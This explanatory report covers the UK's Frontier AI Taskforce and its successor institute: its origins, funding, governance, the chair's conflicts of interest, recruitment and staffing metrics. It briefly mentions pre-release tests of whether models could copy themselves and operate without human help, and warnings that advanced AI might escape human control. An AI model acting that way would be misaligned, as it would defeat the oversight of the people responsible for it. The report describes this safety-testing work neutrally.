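# The UK Frontier AI Taskforce: hiring AI researchers into government in 2023, and what became of the institute they built

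## What was the Frontier AI Taskforce, and why did Britain create it?

The Frontier AI Taskforce was a team inside the British government that recruited AI researchers in 2023 to test the most advanced AI models for dangers. It began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, and Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June. In November 2023 the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute still tests models from the leading companies, often before their public release.

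### Frontier AI and evaluations

The models in question are foundation models, which developers train on huge amounts of text, images or other data and people can then use for many purposes. ChatGPT runs on one. In October 2023 the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. A model at the frontier in 2023 therefore stops counting as frontier AI when better ones arrive.

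Other definitions include potential danger as a criterion. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper from the AI policy institute GovAI, reserves the term for highly capable foundation models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety and global security. Under the British government's definition, a model qualifies if it is as capable as the best models, and testers still have to find out whether it is dangerous. People also use "frontier AI" loosely to mean the few companies that build such models, which for British ministers in 2023 were mostly OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

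An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold. Testers write a set of tasks, run the model on them and count how often it succeeds. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of computer security tasks, such as finding weaknesses in code or developing malware, graded by the experience a person would need to do them. In late 2023 models completed apprentice-level tasks 9% of the time. By 2025 the figure was 50%, and the institute had tested a model that could complete tasks meant for experts with over ten years' experience.

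The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) notes that such figures describe performance under controlled conditions. A real attack involves a good deal more. Testers can also find a dangerous ability in a model, but they cannot certify that it has none. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, said in TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) that the science was not yet strong enough to rule out all risks.

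### Departments, ministers and civil servants

The Taskforce sat inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). A British department is a branch of central government with its own staff, budget and area of policy. Prime ministers create and abolish departments fairly often. Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister from October 2022 to July 2024, set up DSIT in 2023 as part of a plan to make Britain a "science and technology superpower" by 2030. Dunlop's *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* calls this a rare reorganisation with a clear logic, because it put related areas of policy in one department.

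Ministers are the politicians who run government departments. They are nearly always members of one of the two houses of Parliament, and they keep their posts only as long as the prime minister wants them and their party governs. A department's senior minister is called the secretary of state. At DSIT, the post changed hands twice while the Taskforce existed. Michelle Donelan held it in April 2023, Chloe Smith in May and June, and Donelan again by September.

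Civil servants advise ministers and carry out their decisions, and they stay in their jobs when the party in power changes. The most senior civil servant in a department is the permanent secretary. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) explained that DSIT's permanent secretary was accountable for the Taskforce's spending, and DSIT's ministers were accountable to Parliament for the rest of its work.

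Senior officials also tend to move between subjects. Emran Mian, the director general responsible for digital technologies at DSIT in late 2023, had already been a director general at the education and local government departments. Officials with such careers learn how government works but seldom become specialists in machine learning.

### From national capability to safety research

On 24 April 2023 Sunak and Donelan announced £100 million of start-up money for the Foundation Model Taskforce, which ministers had first mentioned a month earlier in an update of Britain's foreign and defence policy. Its purpose was mostly economic. In the press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers promised "sovereign" national capabilities in foundation models. They did not define "sovereign", which usually means under a country's own control. The money was for foundation model infrastructure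 and for buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Ministers modelled the taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's COVID-19 vaccines, and cited research suggesting that wide use of foundation models could triple the growth rate of national productivity.

Safety was already part of the plan. Donelan called the safety and reliability of these systems the greatest capability that Britain could develop. Her aim was to build trust so that the public and businesses would adopt AI with more confidence, rather than to guard against weapons or loss of control.

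Seven weeks later, on 12 June, Sunak (2023) presented the same £100 million as safety funding. In *PM London Tech Week speech*, he said that with this money Britain was "dedicating more funding to AI safety than any other government". He now put AI in public services under a separate heading of his strategy, along with £900 million for computing. The journalist Freddie Hayward (2023) immediately noticed the change, and in *Is the government's approach to AI hardening?* he compared the speech with the April press release and found that the earlier emphasis had been less on safety and more on building models for economic growth.

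Ministers named Hogarth as chair on 18 June. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* made safety research a key focus for the months before an international summit that Britain was to host. By September, the Frontier AI Taskforce described its mission as building a research team that could evaluate risk at the frontier of AI. Its progress report covers advisers, recruits, partner organisations and computing, but does not mention the promised pilots in public services.

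The order of events is much better documented than the motives. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 helps explain why the Taskforce existed. According to The Observer, Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, had introduced Sunak to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, shortly before Sunak became prime minister. Sunak saw an early demonstration and liked it, but the reaction to ChatGPT still surprised him. That release cannot fully explain the later turn to safety, though, because the April press release already mentions ChatGPT by name. The open letter in which Elon Musk and others proposed a pause in AI development cannot fully explain that turn either. IBTimes UK's *British government announces £100 million investment into new AI Taskforce* shows that the letter was already public when the government announced the money.

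The new developments came in May and early June. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the dangers, and BusinessCloud connected his departure with Sunak's speech. In late May, Sunak and his officials were looking for ways to tighten the rules on AI, according to RNA News' *Rishi Sunak races to tighten rules for AI*. By then, industry figures were calling the government's two-month-old policy paper on AI regulation out of date.

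On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. In their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they acknowledged risks from disinformation to "existential threats". The policy was then halfway through its change, and the statement covers both capability and safety. The three executives agreed to work with the Taskforce on AI capability and better public services, and the next sentence is about safety.

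Two people with knowledge of the meeting gave TIME another account. They said Sunak surprised his visitors by turning from economic opportunities to risks, then got each of them to agree to let the government test new models before release. They also said he asked why the three had signed a declaration that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The best-known declaration to make that comparison came out on 30 May, six days after the meeting, so either Downing Street already knew about the signatures or the sources confused two episodes. The promise of access is better supported, because Sunak announced it publicly on 12 June.

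Clifford had a hand in much of this. In April the government had named him as its adviser on the Taskforce's development until a chair took over. TIME's *Matt Clifford* (2024) credits him with helping to design the body that spring. Clifford goes further on his own website, where he writes that he led the design work. (He now runs international affairs at Anthropic.)

Clifford was also speaking publicly about severe risks. In June The Irish Times' *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023) reported his view that within two years AI could be behind advances that "kill many humans". He replied that headlines of this sort did not reflect his views, according to the IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister's adviser warns*, although in the same interview he had called even the short-term risks "pretty scary". He was working on the Taskforce's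 design at the time and probably pushed it towards safety, but the two accounts of his role credit him with the design and do not mention the change of purpose.

Hayward pointed out that despite the new language, Sunak had proposed no new regulation, and Britain still wanted to regulate more lightly than the European Union. A testing team suited that position because it let ministers respond to the warnings without passing a law. Hogarth gave much the same reasoning a year later in the AI Safety Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024), where he argued that premature regulation could harm innovation and that policymakers needed measurements of the risks first.

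### Companies judging their own products

Clifford explained the problem most fully to MPs on 8 November 2023, in a hearing recorded in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). OpenAI had finished GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022, then spent six months testing it, largely with its own staff and a few outside contractors. Clifford thought this was responsible but saw two weaknesses in it. Private companies cannot test properly for the most extreme cyber and biological threats because they do not know what those threats are; national security agencies handle them. And OpenAI was able to wait because it had no serious rival at the time. A company with competitors would go without customers for every month it spent testing.

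This was becoming more pressing as investment in AI models grew. Clifford expected the models of 2024 to have 10 to 100 times the investment of GPT-4, whose training had reportedly cost about $60 million. More investment generally produced more capable models, but nobody, including the developers, could predict which abilities would appear. Clifford was speaking a week after the summit and defending a project he had helped to run, but his point about commercial pressure does not depend on his word because it follows from the companies' position.

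The Frontier AI Taskforce said more bluntly that without a neutral third party to develop the tests, AI companies would be "marking their own homework". ARC Evals, an outside non-profit, had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release, to see whether the models could copy themselves and operate without human help. But a small non-profit lacked a government's knowledge of secret threats and its public authority.

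The British government had very few people who could do the job either. DSIT employed about 1,500 civil servants, and Hogarth wrote in the September progress report that when he arrived in June, only one of them was a frontier AI researcher, with three years' experience in the field. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused his doctorate to join in April after Donelan recruited him.

The figure comes from Hogarth, whose task was to raise it, and it covers only one department, so it leaves out whatever expertise the intelligence agencies had. In the AI Safety Institute's May 2024 report, Hogarth also dropped the word "frontier" and called Rajkumar the department's only "AI researcher", which is a larger claim. The same report gives Rajkumar's job as AI policy adviser to the secretary of state. If that is right, DSIT had nobody whose main work was testing models.

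The government lacked state capacity in AI, meaning the ability to do the work itself. It had almost no researchers of its own who could check a company's account of its tests. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had said in May 2023 that the technology was so complicated that nobody in government could get it right. Hogarth quoted the remark in his report as a fair description of the situation at the time, but said it could not be allowed to stay true.

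### Names and dates

- **April 2023:** The government announces £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce.
- **June 2023:** Sunak presents the £100 million as money for AI safety, and Hogarth becomes chair.
- **September 2023:** The team takes the name Frontier AI Taskforce.
- **November 2023:** At the end of the summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* announces the Taskforce's successor, with Hogarth still in the chair.
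- **July 2024:** The Labour Party wins the general election, and Keir Starmer replaces Sunak as prime minister.
- **February 2025:** Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, renames the body the AI Security Institute, as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2025) confirmed in a letter to Parliament.
- **July 2026:** Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, dissolves DSIT. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute moves to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the work of the others.

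## How much authority did a chair from outside government have?

Hogarth could decide what the Taskforce worked on first and take a problem straight to the prime minister. But DSIT and the Treasury kept control of the Taskforce's money, and he had no legal power over AI companies.

### Reporting lines and money

Hogarth reported jointly to Sunak and the technology secretary. In September 2023 he told a House of Lords committee that he had been instructed to do so, and to quickly build a research team that could help the government find suitable guardrails for AI (Communications and Digital Committee, *Large language models*, transcript, 2023). The head of a team in a British department normally answers to a more senior official, who answers to the permanent secretary, but Hogarth could bypass these officials and go directly to the two politicians.

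The government announced that the Taskforce would have the same "agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce, so that its chair, Hogarth, could make decisions quickly. Delegated authority usually means that a minister or permanent secretary lets someone else make certain decisions, often up to a spending limit. The announcement did not specify a limit or list any decisions Hogarth could make alone. In September the Taskforce said it followed the same rules as the rest of government.

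If Hogarth wanted a security company to test a model, he could choose which risk to test for and suggest the company, but the money was DSIT's. The permanent secretary, Sarah Munby, was the department's accounting officer, so she had to answer personally to Parliament for whether it was spent properly. DSIT also needed the Treasury's approval for some large or unusual spending, and the cost went into its annual accounts. A call from Downing Street might speed up these steps, but DSIT still had to follow them.

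Hogarth's freedom therefore lay mostly in choosing priorities, partners and recruits. He told the peers that the team had chosen to start with national security, and that in its first 11 weeks it had spent mainly on bringing researchers into government. He worked unpaid and alongside his day job, which limited how closely he could manage the work.

The chair depended on the companies' goodwill for access to their models. They had promised early access, but no law obliged them to provide it. The Taskforce's successor gained no power to compel access either. Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, told the Lords committee that the new institute was not a regulator and would not determine government regulation.

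The joint reporting line continued after Sunak left office. In August 2025 Starmer chose Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, as his AI adviser. According to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI Adviser* (2025), she would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary and divide her time between Downing Street and the institute.

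### The Vaccine Taskforce as a model

Kate Bingham, a biotechnology venture capitalist, chaired the Vaccine Taskforce in 2020 and reported directly to Boris Johnson, then prime minister. Tech Monitor described that taskforce as having the authority to make decisions and investments faster than government normally could. Like Bingham, Hogarth was an investor in the field his taskforce covered and reported directly to the prime minister.

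Bingham and Hogarth had very different jobs, though. Bingham's team had to choose among vaccines that companies were already developing and order doses before anyone knew which ones would work. Hogarth's team had to create many of its tests and then persuade AI companies to let it run them. Bingham could bargain with vaccine makers because they wanted the government's orders, but the AI companies did not need the Taskforce as a customer.

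The Vaccine Taskforce also had billions of pounds to spend in an emergency. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge who gave evidence alongside Hogarth, said the AI team's £100 million was spread over five years. He estimated that Britain's main public research funder had about £7 billion a year, and he was nervous about how much attention an investment as small as the AI team's was getting.

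The peers were more worried that Hogarth would struggle to spend the £100 million. He had ten researchers with real frontier expertise by then, and Baroness Harding, who had run England's COVID-19 testing and tracing programme, observed that the money would pay for a lot of researchers. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, asked what the public would get for it. Hogarth said he would feel he had done a good job if the average British person felt safer and saw a tangible benefit in daily life. That is a reasonable aim, but it is much harder to check than the delivery of a vaccine.

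Lawrence also had doubts about putting the team in DSIT. He said a central group of specialists can absorb new expertise quickly but struggles to spread it through the rest of the organisation. He also wondered why, if security was the priority, the work was not in the Ministry of Defence. The United States had recently set up an AI task force under its deputy secretary of defence.

### Ilott and the advisory board

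Hogarth had never worked in government, and joked in the September progress report that he was still learning to speak "civil service". Ollie Ilott became the Taskforce's director and led its officials day to day. His previous job was leading the domestic side of Sunak's private office, the small group of officials who handle a prime minister's papers, meetings and decisions. Earlier, he had run the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team in the first year of the pandemic and worked on the Brexit negotiations and legislation.

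Ilott knew how Downing Street and the departments made decisions, and he probably still knew most of the people who made them. Hogarth thanked Sunak for releasing Ilott, which is some of the best evidence that the line to the prime minister was useful. Hogarth also credited Ilott with "General Groves" energy. Leslie Groves was the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project and got its scientists the people, sites and materials they needed to build the atomic bomb.

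The Taskforce also had an expert advisory board, with seven initial members:

| Member | Position in September 2023 |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of deep learning |
| Paul Christiano | Co-founder of the Alignment Research Center, formerly at OpenAI |
| Anne Keast-Butler | Director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency |
| Matt Collins | Deputy national security adviser |
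| Alex van Someren | Chief scientific adviser for national security |
| Helen Stokes-Lampard | Family doctor and chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges |
| Matt Clifford (vice chair) | Sunak's joint representative for the AI summit |

Hogarth wanted people who understood the models to work with people who understood the threats, and he thought this was the first time that Bengio, Christiano, Keast-Butler and Collins had sat on a board together. Their role was to advise, and the progress report gave them no control over spending or staff.

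Harding said the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and that Hogarth seemed to be building a team from a single discipline. She reminded him that Mary Warnock, whose inquiry led to Britain's law on embryo research, was a philosopher, not a biologist. Hogarth asked for patience because he was only 11 weeks into the job, and said more members would follow. He also pointed to Stokes-Lampard as someone who saw how patients used ChatGPT. He defended starting with security, saying that a start-up that tries to do everything at once tends to achieve nothing.

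His defence made sense for a team with a summit seven weeks away. It is less convincing for the years that followed, because in 2026 the AI Security Institute still described its advisory board as leaders in national security and machine learning.

### An investor who wanted a slower race

Hogarth studied engineering at Cambridge, specialising in machine learning, and co-founded Songkick, a live music company, in 2007. He told the peers he had "real scar tissue around monopolies", having sued Ticketmaster for anti-competitive behaviour while running Songkick. From 2018 he co-wrote the annual *State of AI* report, and in 2021 he set up Plural, an investment firm, with Taavet Hinrikus, a founder of the payments company Wise. By the time of his appointment he had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups.

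In April 2023 Ian Hogarth published an essay in the Financial Times that asked the industry he invested in to slow down. He warned that "God-like AI" might escape human control and destroy humanity or make it obsolete, according to Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023). He wanted companies to cooperate more, spend more on alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) and accept some government oversight. Today in the Markets reports that he also made two stronger proposals, that legislators question the heads of AI laboratories under oath and that governments create an international research agency modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

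Near the end of *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, Hogarth also wrote about his younger sister Rosemary, a doctor who died of a brain tumour in 2015 while the family hoped for a new treatment. He understood why people wanted to believe that a superhuman intelligence would solve such problems.

Two months later he had a government job, but it gave him no power to do what he had proposed, such as slowing companies down or making their executives testify. He could only have their models tested, and only if the companies cooperated.

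### The investments

The investments that gave Hogarth his contacts also gave him a financial interest in the companies his team would test. Ministers addressed this when they announced his appointment. Hogarth had agreed to measures that included selling his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them, and ministers promised that measures for each potential conflict would be in place from the start of his role.

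Hogarth gave the peers more detail in September. He and Munby had gone through every investment he had made, decided which ones fell within the Taskforce's scope and agreed what to do about each. He said the process had been "reasonably expensive" and that there was some lunacy in taking an unpaid job and then giving up valuable shares to do it. Stowell wanted the steps made public, partly for Hogarth's own protection. He said he welcomed scrutiny, but that the sales were a reason to wait until everything was done before publishing.

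Stowell wrote to the department ten days later. Munby (2023) replied on 19 October that the agreement she and Hogarth had signed was commercially sensitive, and refused to publish it. She summarised the approach instead and offered to meet. According to her letter, she and Hogarth were still "putting in place" measures for his holdings four months after the appointment.

DSIT took another year to publish the names of the companies. Its *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2024) first appeared on 18 October 2024, 16 months after Hogarth started. The February 2025 version lists four investments that DSIT considered directly within the Taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. Hogarth had sold his shares in the first three. He had also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company, although DSIT considered it out of scope.

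The sales used June 2023 prices, so he gained nothing if a company's value rose between his appointment and the sale. This sensible rule removes most of the concern about the delay, because without it a chair could have profited from good news about a company while his own team was preparing to test its models.

Stability AI, which makes image generators, was an exception. Hogarth kept a shareholding but arranged not to gain personally from it. The company's head of public policy, Ben Brooks, had sat beside him at the Lords hearing and welcomed his appointment. Hogarth did not appear to favour the company. He told the peers that firms such as Stability AI and Meta released open models partly for business reasons, not out of altruism.

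The agreement allowed him many outside business interests. He stayed a general partner at Plural, became or remained a director of six companies, and kept other investments that DSIT judged to be outside the institute's work. The register does not name all of these investments, so outsiders cannot check that judgment. He had to stay out of government purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and he could not pass on confidential information. At Plural, he had to withdraw from decisions about investments directly within the institute's scope, and from any direct economic interest in those companies. An exemption applied where he counted as a passive minority investor in a collective fund.

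Plural later caused him some awkward publicity by moving its headquarters from London to Estonia while he was chairing a British government body. City AM reported the move in *AI Security Institute chair moves investment firm away from UK*. Plural said the move would make it more efficient and flexible, and that it would keep its British operations. Nothing in the published terms prevented the move.

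Other critics looked beyond Hogarth to the advisory board. Two days before the summit, Byline Times published *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), an investigation of the board by The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit. Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First, had raised £130 million the year before from investors including two founders of DeepMind. Bengio's research institute had received about $10 million from Google since 2016. Christiano had worked at OpenAI until 2021, and The Citizens asked DSIT whether he still had a financial interest in it.

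DSIT did not reply to that question or to a general request for comment. Christiano's possible interest was the most serious of the three, because any shares would have given an adviser a direct financial stake in a company whose models the Taskforce wanted to test. DSIT could have settled the matter with a short answer. The board's leaders also had business links with each other. A later UK government register of Clifford's interests lists an investment in Plural and a holding in Phasecraft, the quantum computing company that Hogarth chairs, but does not show whether Clifford had either in 2023.

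### How long Hogarth stayed

DSIT's register lists three consecutive terms for Hogarth. The first ran from 12 June 2023 to 11 December 2024, although the same document elsewhere dates his appointment to 14 June. The second lasted only until 9 February 2025, and the third, under the institute's new name, ran to 9 December 2025. Both later terms began under Labour, so Hogarth kept the job after Sunak, who had picked him, lost power.

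He seems to have stayed on after the last of those dates, since the institute's website still listed him as chair in June 2026. In September Leung became vice-chair and gave up her full-time posts for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) does not name the chair. The government does not appear to have announced a successor, and Hogarth is probably the only person to have held the post.

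The director's job has changed hands more often. DSIT promoted Ilott to interim director general for AI in 2025, and Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's former AI chief, replaced him as interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026. Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and former government adviser who had helped set up the institute, succeeded him, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

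## Who was hired, and how many came from frontier AI companies?

Most of the people Hogarth announced in 2023 came from universities and non-profits. Of the recruits named in the two progress reports the Taskforce published before the Bletchley summit, only Jade Leung came directly from a frontier AI company. Geoffrey Irving of Google DeepMind followed in February 2024. The government never published most of the other researchers' names, so outsiders cannot work out what share of the whole team came from such companies.

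### The recruits before the summit

Donelan had brought Nitarshan Rajkumar, a doctoral student, into DSIT before Hogarth arrived. By July 2023 Rajkumar and Hogarth were recruiting together. Hogarth recalled in *AI Safety Institute* (2024) that one candidate told them they might get some good people but doubted they would ever get someone like Irving.

The Taskforce's first senior hires were academics. Yarin Gal, who ran a machine learning group at Oxford, became research director. He kept his post as an associate professor, according to the Taskforce's September report, which did not give the number of days he would work for the government. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge who led a group working on deep learning and AI alignment, was hired to help plan the research programme before the summit. He stayed for six months, then went back to academia and to advocacy on AI safety.

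Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang had founded the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops new ways to govern powerful technologies. They came on secondment (a temporary posting while employed elsewhere) to help design tests of how frontier models affect society.

The September report also mentions Heidy Khlaaf, who had led the safety evaluation of Codex, a programming model, while at OpenAI. She was leading the Taskforce's joint work with Trail of Bits, a partner security company, and was not a Taskforce hire.

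The Taskforce did not name the rest of the early team. It wrote only that its researchers had "experience from" two companies, DeepMind and Microsoft, and three safety research groups: Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, which are non-profits, and the Center for Human Compatible AI, which is part of the University of California, Berkeley. "Experience from" DeepMind could mean a job someone had just left or an internship years earlier.

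The Frontier AI Taskforce announced Leung's arrival in its October report. She had led OpenAI's work on the governance of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. The Taskforce said she had focused on regulation, international governance and safety protocols for the company's coming models. Her doctoral thesis at Oxford was also on AI governance.

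Leung, the Taskforce's only named recruit from a frontier company, was a governance specialist. Hogarth still could not name a recruit who had just left a job building models at such a company. Leung probably knew how a frontier company made its safety decisions, which would have helped a team that depended on companies for access. She was the institute's chief technology officer by May 2024 and kept that job until September 2026.

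The October report also introduced Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive and co-founder of the non-profit Humane Intelligence. That summer she had helped lead a very large public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacker conference, in which participants tried to make AI models misbehave. Before that she had run a team on the ethics and accountability of machine learning at Twitter, which did not build frontier models.

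Chowdhury was to work on the social effects of AI and on what the Taskforce called safety infrastructure. The terms of her appointment are unclear. The October report did not give her a title, although Hogarth later wrote that he had announced her as a research director. She was still running Humane Intelligence when she joined. By 5 February she and the institute had agreed to find "other ways of collaborating", partly so that she could continue her other projects. Her formal role lasted about three months.

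### Irving and Summerfield

In the same February report, Hogarth announced that Irving was joining as a research director. The candidate had doubted in July that this would happen.

Irving had spent eight years in machine learning and worked at two frontier companies. At Google Brain he helped lead a team that used neural networks to prove theorems. He then led a team at OpenAI that worked on safety and aligning language models, and later ran the Scalable Alignment Team at Google DeepMind. He is best known for a proposal called debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a person judges between them. The hope is that people can judge the argument even when the question is too hard for them to answer alone.

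Irving was a much better example than Leung of a technical researcher leaving a frontier company for the British government. But Hogarth announced his hiring three months after the summit, when the Taskforce had already been renamed.

Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, became a research director at the same time, leading work on how AI affects society. He had begun collaborating with DeepMind when it was still a small start-up. Hogarth did not say whether Summerfield would keep his Oxford post or how much time he would spend at the institute. Two of the three research directors, Gal and Summerfield, now came from Oxford.

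### Did researchers leave industry for government?

In February 2024, Hogarth praised the "remarkable people who have chosen to leave industry and join us", giving only Leung as an example. His praise encouraged the story people often tell about the taskforce, that AI researchers gave up jobs at the leading companies to work for the state.

The progress reports up to that point name nine people who worked on the team or, in Rajkumar's case, helped start it. Rajkumar, Gal, Krueger and Summerfield came from universities. Siddarth, Huang and Chowdhury came from non-profits. Only Leung and Irving came straight from frontier companies.

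These nine are a small and unusual sample. Hogarth had about ten researchers in September 2023 and 23 in February 2024, and several of the nine had left by then or were never ordinary staff. So the government did not publish the previous employers of most of the 23, some of whom may well have come from DeepMind or OpenAI.

Probably few of them were senior people who had come straight from those companies, though. Hogarth used each progress report to advertise for more researchers, so he would have had every reason to announce it if a well-known scientist had resigned from Anthropic to join him. This reasoning doesn't apply to junior researchers, because a government would not normally announce their appointments one by one.

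In October 2023 Hogarth said the Taskforce's hardest challenge so far had been persuading leading AI researchers to join the government. AI companies offered far more money, as well as prestige and the chance to learn from the best people in the field. Academics had less to give up, since Gal could keep his job at Oxford and Krueger could return to his research after six months. A researcher at OpenAI would usually have had to resign.

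Some people in the companies helped the Taskforce without joining it. On a visit to the San Francisco Bay Area, Hogarth learned that AI researchers had been telling their contacts to apply. He wrote in the Taskforce's October report that others had used up some of their goodwill with company leaders to argue for its work. In May 2024 the institute announced an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit there.

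Later descriptions of the staff also make it hard to count how many came from frontier AI companies. A spring 2026 job advert for the AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations* describes researchers and engineers "who would typically work at frontier AI labs". That describes how employable they are, and could be true of someone who had never worked at a frontier company. The advert also mentions recruiting from such companies, start-ups and other sectors. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute's website was still advertising "senior alumni from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford", which would be true even if it referred only to Leung, Irving and Summerfield.

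The best public list of later recruits comes from the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring. Its *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) names 15 people whom the institute reported between April and October 2025, all on temporary 24-month appointments. They include Vicky Langstone, head of testing, and Benjamin Hilton, head of alignment. Seven of the 15 had engineering jobs. The list covers only well-paid or senior staff hired without the usual open competition, and it doesn't give their previous employers.

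Two of the institute's most important leaders came from frontier AI companies, as the popular account says, but nobody has published the evidence to show whether that is true of the staff in general. Most of the people publicly named from the months before the summit did not come from those companies.

### Years of experience

The Taskforce measured its progress by its researchers' total years of experience in frontier AI. Hogarth introduced the measure tentatively in September 2023, writing that "if this is our metric", the team had increased the government's capacity by an order of magnitude in 11 weeks. By October he was describing it as a standard the Taskforce held itself accountable to, and in February 2024 he called it "our core KPI" (key performance indicator).

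| Date | Years of frontier AI experience | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 | 1 |
| September 2023 | Over 50 | About 10 |
| 30 October 2023 | 150 | Not published |
| January to February 2024 | 168 | 23 |
| May 2024 | Not published | Over 30 |

The measure's one advantage over a headcount was that it accounted for experience. Government could easily have hired 20 recent graduates and announced that it had 20 AI researchers. Experienced people were much scarcer, and the Taskforce needed some quickly because it had only months to prepare for the summit.

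But the Taskforce did not define frontier AI experience. Rajkumar's three years probably included research for his doctorate, since he had paused it only that April. If academic research counted, much of the total could have come from people who had never worked on the largest models. Few people could have had ten years' experience of systems like ChatGPT, because such systems were newer than that.

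The starting point may also have been counted more strictly than the later totals. In October Hogarth described Rajkumar as the only frontier AI researcher the department employed "full time" in June. He did not limit the 150 years of experience to full-time staff, and by then the team included Gal, who still worked at Oxford. If the total included Gal's whole career, it counted all of his experience even though he worked for the government only part of the week. Counting Krueger's and the secondees' years raises a similar problem, because they were likely to leave.

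The October figure is especially hard to convert into a number of people. The Taskforce announced that it had "tripled the capacity" of its research team in seven weeks, but the only figures behind the claim are the team's combined years of experience, which rose from 50 to 150. In September about ten researchers had 50 years of experience between them, or roughly five each. At that average, 150 years would have required 30 researchers, but the institute had only 23 technical researchers the following February. Either the autumn recruits were much more experienced than the summer ones, or the October total included people the institute did not count as technical researchers in February, or both.

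Growth then slowed sharply, with the total rising by only 18 years from November to January. Some of that rise may not have come from hiring. If work at the Taskforce counted as experience, a team of about 20 people would have gained five years in three months by staying in their jobs. The total also kept rising while Krueger and Chowdhury, two of the best-known recruits, were leaving, so it did not reveal their departures.

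The measure also doesn't show how good or how senior anyone was. Irving's eight years would add less to the total than three researchers with Rajkumar's three years each, although Irving had led teams at two frontier companies. It leaves out unfilled jobs too. When the institute announced its 168 years of experience, it was still advertising for a head of engineering and for people to lead teams in cyber and safeguards, two of the areas in which it planned to test models.

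Hogarth's next progress report, the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), gives the number of technical researchers and does not mention years of experience. The institute seems to have used headcounts ever since. Hogarth did not explain the change, but a headcount is easier to understand and easier for outsiders to check.

### Headcount from 2024 to 2026

In February 2024 Hogarth set a target of 50 to 60 people by the end of the year. He seems to have meant technical researchers, since he gave the target in the same sentence as the figure of 23. By late May there were over 30. That month, according to Research Professional News, a committee of MPs called the team "impressive and growing" and urged the next government to let it keep recruiting.

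The institute had been adding a little over two researchers a month. To reach the target, it needed to add about two and a half to four a month for the rest of 2024, a period that included a general election and a change of government. The institute does not appear to have published a figure for December, so it is unclear whether it met the target on time.

The institute did eventually pass 60. In DSIT's last annual report, published in July 2026, Emran Mian, by then the department's permanent secretary, wrote that the institute had grown to over 100 technical staff (DSIT, 2026). That may also have met a goal Hogarth set in September 2023, when he said he planned to grow the team by another order of magnitude. For a team of ten, that would mean about 100 people. If he meant years of experience, the goal would have been about 500 years, and the last published total was 168.

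"Technical staff" may be a wider group than the "technical researchers" of 2024. The 2025 appointments include software engineers, a technical programme manager and a chief information security officer, not all of whom would count as researchers. Some of the growth from 30 to 100 could therefore come from counting a wider group, though probably not most of it.

Many of these people were also on short contracts. DSIT's *Appointments by exception since 4 July 2024* explains that the institute had made short-term appointments of people with skills the civil service lacked. A team that hires for two years at a time has to replace many of its staff regularly to stay the same size, and a headcount of "over 100" does not show how many people have joined and left.

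The institute's total staff is larger because it also employs policy officials, operations staff and people who work with the security agencies. Early totals are hard to find, but in February 2024 a DSIT minister, Saqib Bhatti (2024), said in *Artificial Intelligence* that the institute and the department's AI policy directorate together had roughly 200 officials. The 23 technical researchers were about a ninth of that combined group.

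By 2026 the institute was about that big on its own, although its job adverts give different figures. The advert for a deputy director, which closed on 6 April, gives "around 250 staff". Another from the same year, the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, gives "approximately 200", over 100 of them technical. The difference may come from how contractors, secondees or vacancies were counted, or one figure may have been out of date.

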